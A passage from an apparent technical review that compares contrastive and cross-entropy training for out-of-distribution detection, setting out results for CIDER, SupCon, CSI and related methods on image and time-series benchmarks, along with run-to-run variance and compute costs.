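| CIFAR-10, near | 88.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.7 | 91.2 | 92.2 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.3 | 80.9 | 80.2 | 73.1 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 77.8 | 79.8 | 82.9 | 80.5 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.3 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 80.6 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 90.1 | 90.9 | 88.1 | 90.7 |
| ImageNet-1K, near | 76.0 | 75.9 | 77.0 | 69.0 |
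| ImageNet-1K, far | 85.2 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 92.2 |

CIDER did best of the four methods on CIFAR-10 and on the far outliers of ImageNet-1K. On near outliers, it came last on the three datasets with more classes than CIFAR-10, and it scored about 7 points below the method that uses the highest class probability on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K.

CIDER uses a nearest-neighbour score, so comparing it with an ordinary classifier that uses the same score shows more clearly what its training contributes. CIDER was 1.8 points better than that classifier on far outliers for CIFAR-10 but 1.9 points worse for CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K, it was 2.0 points better on far outliers and 2.1 points worse on near ones.

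Even on CIFAR-10, methods without a contrastive loss did better than CIDER. LogitNorm, for example, reached 92.3% on near outliers and 96.7% on far ones. On ImageNet-1K, the best post-hoc method was ASH, which removes many of a network's activations before scoring. It reached 78.2% on near outliers and 95.7% on far ones, but only 75.3% on the near outliers of CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere. NPOS, which like CIDER trains its encoder without a linear classifier, was slightly ahead of ASH on the far outliers of ImageNet-200, at 94.5% against 93.9%.

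Zhang and colleagues suggest that, on large datasets, training methods may need larger networks or longer training. By default they train for 100 epochs on CIFAR and ImageNet-200, but they use a method's own settings where possible. Under the same benchmark's rules, Genç and colleagues found cross-entropy the most consistent of the four losses they compared.

A larger network did not give the prototype methods a clear lead on near outliers. In Kasarla and colleagues' ResNet-34 comparison on CIFAR-100, an ordinary classifier reached a near-OOD AUROC of 79.1% with GEN, a score based on how spread out the class probabilities are. This matched PALM and beat CIDER by 3.7 points. The prototype methods were better overall, however. With a nearest-neighbour score, the ordinary network's average FPR95 was 48.0%, 4.7 points higher than CIDER's and 9.7 points higher than PALM's.

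### A better average, worse near-OOD detection

The results of Seifi and colleagues with CIFAR-100 as ID show how an average can hide a loss on near outliers. The AUROC (%) was:

| OOD dataset | Cross-entropy | SupCon with prototypes | OPSupCon with real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2 | 73.1 | 71.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 80.6 | 81.1 | 82.7 |
| MNIST | 75.0 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| iNaturalist | 79.2 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
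| Average of the other six | 86.6 | 87.2 | 90.2 |
| Average of all ten | 83.4 | 86.1 | 87.9 |

Average AUROC across the ten sets rose by 4.5 points from cross-entropy to OPSupCon, but AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell by 8.2. MNIST and iNaturalist account for two thirds of the rise. Without MNIST, replacing cross-entropy with SupCon and prototypes would have raised the average by only 0.9 points. A user who expects near outliers would choose a different method from someone who looks only at the average.

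Detection improved on Tiny ImageNet, although it is also near-OOD. One possible reason is that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from 80 Million Tiny Images and differ little in image quality or processing, so a detector has to recognise unfamiliar objects to tell them apart. Tiny ImageNet comes from another source and may contain other clues.

Auxiliary outliers from Textures lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10 in all three comparisons that used them. Energy fine-tuning reduced it from 79.2% to 78.4% for the cross-entropy network and from 73.1% to 71.6% for the SupCon network. Learning to reject textures evidently does not help a network reject unfamiliar objects, such as a new kind of truck. Mixed features, the synthetic alternative, left AUROC unchanged at 73.1%.

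The same reversal appears in Seifi and colleagues' separate comparison with 100 epochs of training. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the highest class probability reached 78.3%, while SSD+ reached 66.5%, CSI 69.2%, and OPSupCon 70.7% with real outliers or 73.5% with mixed features. The reversal did not occur when the two datasets were swapped. Ming and colleagues' main CIFAR-100 results could not reveal the problem because their five OOD datasets do not include CIFAR-10.

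### Why other studies found a near-OOD gain

Winkens and colleagues reported a gain on this same pair, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Their results and those of three other studies fit together better when the cross-entropy figures are set beside the contrastive ones (AUROC, %):

| Study | Score | Cross-entropy | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Mahalanobis | 61.9 | 68.0 |
| Winkens and colleagues, no label smoothing | Class Gaussians | 63.9 | 72.1 |
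| Keshtmand and colleagues | Density | 72.6 | 73.6 |
| Keshtmand and colleagues | Mahalanobis | 73.1 | 74.6 |
| Winkens and colleagues, label smoothing | Class Gaussians | 74.1 | 78.3 |
| Feng and colleagues | Nearest neighbours | 76.9 | 70.1 |
| Seifi and colleagues | Largest class score | 79.2 | 73.1 |

Contrastive training helped in the five comparisons where the ordinary network scored 74.1% or less and hurt in the two where it scored 76.9% or more. The best contrastive result, 78.3%, is below the score of Seifi and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18.

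The choice of score explains much of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues compared the same two training methods with both of their scores, and changing the score turned a gain of 6.1 points into a loss of 6.8. Mahalanobis distance and similar scores work poorly on many cross-entropy embeddings, so contrastive training has more room to improve them than scores based on an ordinary classifier's class outputs, which don't have this weakness.

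Labels and network width probably matter too. Winkens and colleagues used SimCLR alongside cross-entropy, while Seifi and colleagues used SupCon, which can discard the details that distinguish a near outlier. Winkens and colleagues also used a network three times the usual width. At the standard width, their method scored 74.2%, close to the 73.1% that Seifi and colleagues measured for SupCon with prototypes on a ResNet-18. No study in the table varies the labels, width and score together, so their separate effects remain uncertain.

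### When contrastive features did worse

In a 2022 study, Keshtmand and colleagues compared training methods under equal conditions. They trained the same ResNet-50 architecture with cross-entropy, MoCo and SupCon, always for 300 epochs with batches of 256 images, and repeated the measurements eight times. They tested the models on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, some with CIFAR photographs as ID and others with small greyscale images of digits, Japanese characters or clothes.

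They scored each network with Mahalanobis distance, which used the class labels, and with kernel density estimation, which ignored them and measured how densely the training embeddings surround a test image. Averaging their AUROC results over the 16 pairs gives:

| Training | Density, no labels | Mahalanobis, with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 87.7 | 89.1 |
| MoCo | 54.4 | 86.2 |
| SupCon | 86.7 | 90.8 |

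When the score didn't use labels, MoCo was the worst method on every pair and barely better than chance on average. Its embeddings still contained useful information: with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and SVHN as the outliers, AUROC was 57.4% with the density score and 90.8% with Mahalanobis distance.

SupCon beat cross-entropy on 5 of the 16 dataset pairs with the density score and on 14 with Mahalanobis distance. The two exceptions with Mahalanobis distance were CIFAR-100 against SVHN and CIFAR-100 against MNIST, both usually considered far-OOD. On the latter pair, AUROC was 65.6% for cross-entropy, 62.5% for SupCon and 39.8% for MoCo, so MoCo's scores tended to rate handwritten digits as more in-distribution than CIFAR-100 images.

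That result is very different from the 94.2% that Seifi and colleagues reported on the same pair using SupCon with prototypes. Far outliers are therefore not always easy for contrastive networks, and the same loss can look good or bad on a single far-OOD dataset depending on the rest of the method.

Keshtmand and colleagues relate the differences to the number of directions in which embeddings vary strongly. Contrastive training produces several such directions, which they found could help or harm detection, depending on the score used. This is consistent with MoCo's results, which depend heavily on the score.

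### Variation between training runs

CIDER's headline FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 40.85%, lower than the 44.43 ± 3.68% that Ming and colleagues measured over three runs. Results on individual OOD datasets varied more. The headline figure was 12.6% on SVHN and 35.6% on Textures, compared with 20.2 ± 7.0% and 42.2 ± 8.3% over three runs. On LSUN, the headline figure was worse than the three-run average.

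CIDER's headline advantage over KNN+ was 19.4 points. Averaged over three runs, it is 15.8, which is still large, but the reported improvements of many newer methods are only a few points. If two methods' scores each have a standard deviation of 3.7 points across runs, the difference between single runs has a standard deviation of 3.7 × √2 = 5.2 points, so a 5-point lead could easily be chance.

The three-run average may come from different settings than the headline result. Ming and colleagues also give 44.43% as the best average in their test of the prototype update factor α, with α = 0.5, but their stated default is 0.95.

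AUROC was steadier, at 88.2 ± 1.5%. In the OpenOOD results, CIDER's near-OOD AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.8 points on ImageNet-200. When the highest class probability was used as the score on ImageNet-200, AUROC varied by less than 0.1 points.

### One method, two very different results

CSI had an average AUROC of 84.8% on CIFAR-100 in the comparison by Ming and colleagues and 67.8% in the one by Seifi and colleagues, who took the figure from an existing benchmark. The two averages cover different OOD datasets, but three datasets appear in both:

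| OOD dataset | Ming and colleagues | Seifi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 92.7 | 78.6 |
| Places365 | 76.3 | 69.9 |
| Textures | 86.5 | 59.7 |
| Average of these three | 85.1 | 69.4 |
| Average of all datasets | 84.8 | 67.8 |

The gap is 17.0 points overall and 15.7 on the shared datasets, so the choice of outlier datasets explains little of it. Ming and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 for 500 epochs, while the other comparison used a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs.

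Short training may be particularly bad for CSI because its four rotations turn CIFAR-100's 100 classes into 400. In the OpenOOD results, CSI's accuracy on the known CIFAR-100 classes was only 61.6%, compared with 77.3% for cross-entropy, which suggests that CSI was undertrained. On CIFAR-10, where the rotations produce only 40 classes, the two papers' averages are much closer, at 95.7% and 91.4%.

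SSD+ shows no similar drop. Its CIFAR-100 AUROC, averaged over the same three OOD datasets, was 86.8% in Ming and colleagues' comparison and 87.2% in Seifi and colleagues'. A protocol with short training can therefore change the ranking of contrastive methods as well as lower their scores.

CIDER's far-OOD results also differ between papers. Its headline AUROC averages 88.3% over SVHN, Places365 and Textures. OpenOOD adds MNIST and reports an average of 80.5%. If CIDER had averaged the same on the three shared datasets in OpenOOD, its AUROC on MNIST would have been only 57%. OpenOOD's smaller network or different training more likely accounts for part of the gap.

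### ImageNet and pretrained models

Training a contrastive network from scratch on ImageNet takes a lot of compute, so Ming and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-34 on 100 of its classes for 10 epochs, updating only the projection head and the encoder's last block. With a nearest-neighbour score, CIDER beat SupCon on all four OOD datasets, which contained plants, scenes and textures.

These tests compare two contrastive losses with each other but not with cross-entropy, and they use far outliers. The network was already trained to recognise ImageNet's classes, so the experiment tests a small adjustment to existing features, not whether contrastive training from scratch would produce better ones.

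CLIP, which was originally trained with a contrastive loss, offers evidence on a much larger scale. The loss pulls each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the captions of other images. Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP on ImageNet-1K without fine-tuning and compared it with a supervised network of the same architecture. CLIP was much better at detecting far outliers, but neither network was clearly better at detecting near ones. CLIP also learned from much more data, so the contrastive loss may not be the reason for its advantage.

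Zhang and colleagues then made the test more realistic by adding ID images with blur, noise, unusual artistic styles or slightly different sampling. Near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 points for most detectors, because they tended to flag familiar objects in unfamiliar styles as outliers. CLIP kept its far-OOD advantage. Contrastive training with strong image alterations might help here, because it trains a network to ignore such changes, but these results do not isolate that effect.

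### Time series

Lunardi and colleagues included several contrastive baselines in their tests on 158 time-series datasets. The near-OOD FPR95 and the F1 score for recognising the known classes (%) were:

| Method | FPR95, one measurement | F1, one measurement | FPR95, several measurements | F1, several measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, class probability | 67.0 | 79.0 | 62.5 | 70.6 |
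| Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 15.8 | 79.0 | 18.2 | 70.6 |
| SimCLR with cross-entropy | 18.4 | 72.2 | 18.6 | 76.1 |
| KNN+ | 14.5 | 67.5 | 12.3 | 70.2 |
| SSD+ | 12.9 | 67.5 | 10.0 | 70.2 |
| CIDER | 15.4 | 78.9 | 13.8 | 77.8 |

SSD+ seems to have a clear advantage over cross-entropy, but it uses Mahalanobis distance on normalised embeddings, while the cross-entropy row does not normalise them. An ablation on the data with several measurements allows a fairer comparison. It includes a version of cross-entropy that classifies by cosine similarity to class prototypes. The FPR95 (%) was:

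| Training | Neighbours, near | Neighbours, far | Normalised Mahalanobis, near | Normalised Mahalanobis, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 20.7 | 14.7 | 11.2 | 6.6 |
| Cross-entropy on cosines | 11.6 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| SupCon | 12.3 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

With normalised Mahalanobis distance, SupCon was only slightly better than ordinary cross-entropy on near outliers and no better on far ones. Cross-entropy on cosine similarities did better than SupCon in all four columns. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from arranging the embeddings by direction, which does not require comparing pairs of examples.

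Lunardi and colleagues found that adding CIDER's loss for separating prototypes did not help their method either. Near-OOD FPR95 with nearest neighbours rose from 10.2% to 12.5%, while the far-OOD results barely changed.

The small batches in these experiments may have hurt SupCon. With 8 examples per batch and ten equally common classes, a batch would contain on average only 0.7 other examples of an anchor's class. The anchor's only positive would then often be its own altered copy, which could explain SupCon's low F1 on data with one measurement at a time.

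### The cost of contrastive training

For CIFAR-100, Ming and colleagues trained their contrastive networks for 500 epochs and their ordinary classifiers for 200. CIDER also uses two copies of every image, so it processes 50 million images during training, counting repeats, compared with 10 million for an ordinary classifier. Other methods train for even longer. Winkens and colleagues, for example, used 1,000 epochs of contrastive pretraining.

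Large batches need more memory. SimCLR's default batch has 4,096 images, while CIDER and OPSupCon use 512. Ming and colleagues ran small and medium batches on a consumer graphics card but used a data-centre GPU for large batches and larger networks. CIDER did better than SupCon at every batch size they tested, so it is an alternative for users with less memory. Zhang and colleagues could not test CSI on ImageNet because it exceeded their computing resources.

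Contrastive training does not necessarily reduce accuracy on the known classes. On CIFAR-100, Ming and colleagues measured 76.1% for CIDER and 75.0% for SupCon, both slightly better than cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, SupCon reached 94.6% and cross-entropy 94.2%, while SimCLR combined with cross-entropy reached 93.1%. In the OpenOOD tests, however, CSI reached 91.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.1% for cross-entropy.

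Contrastive detectors can also be slower. Zhang and colleagues report that nearest-neighbour scores, including CIDER's, can take orders of magnitude longer to compute than simple scores on a batch of 200 images. Sun and colleagues measured an increase of only 3.5 milliseconds per image, so the slowdown probably depends on how the search is implemented. Storing training embeddings also creates a privacy risk, because an attacker may be able to extract information about the training images from them.
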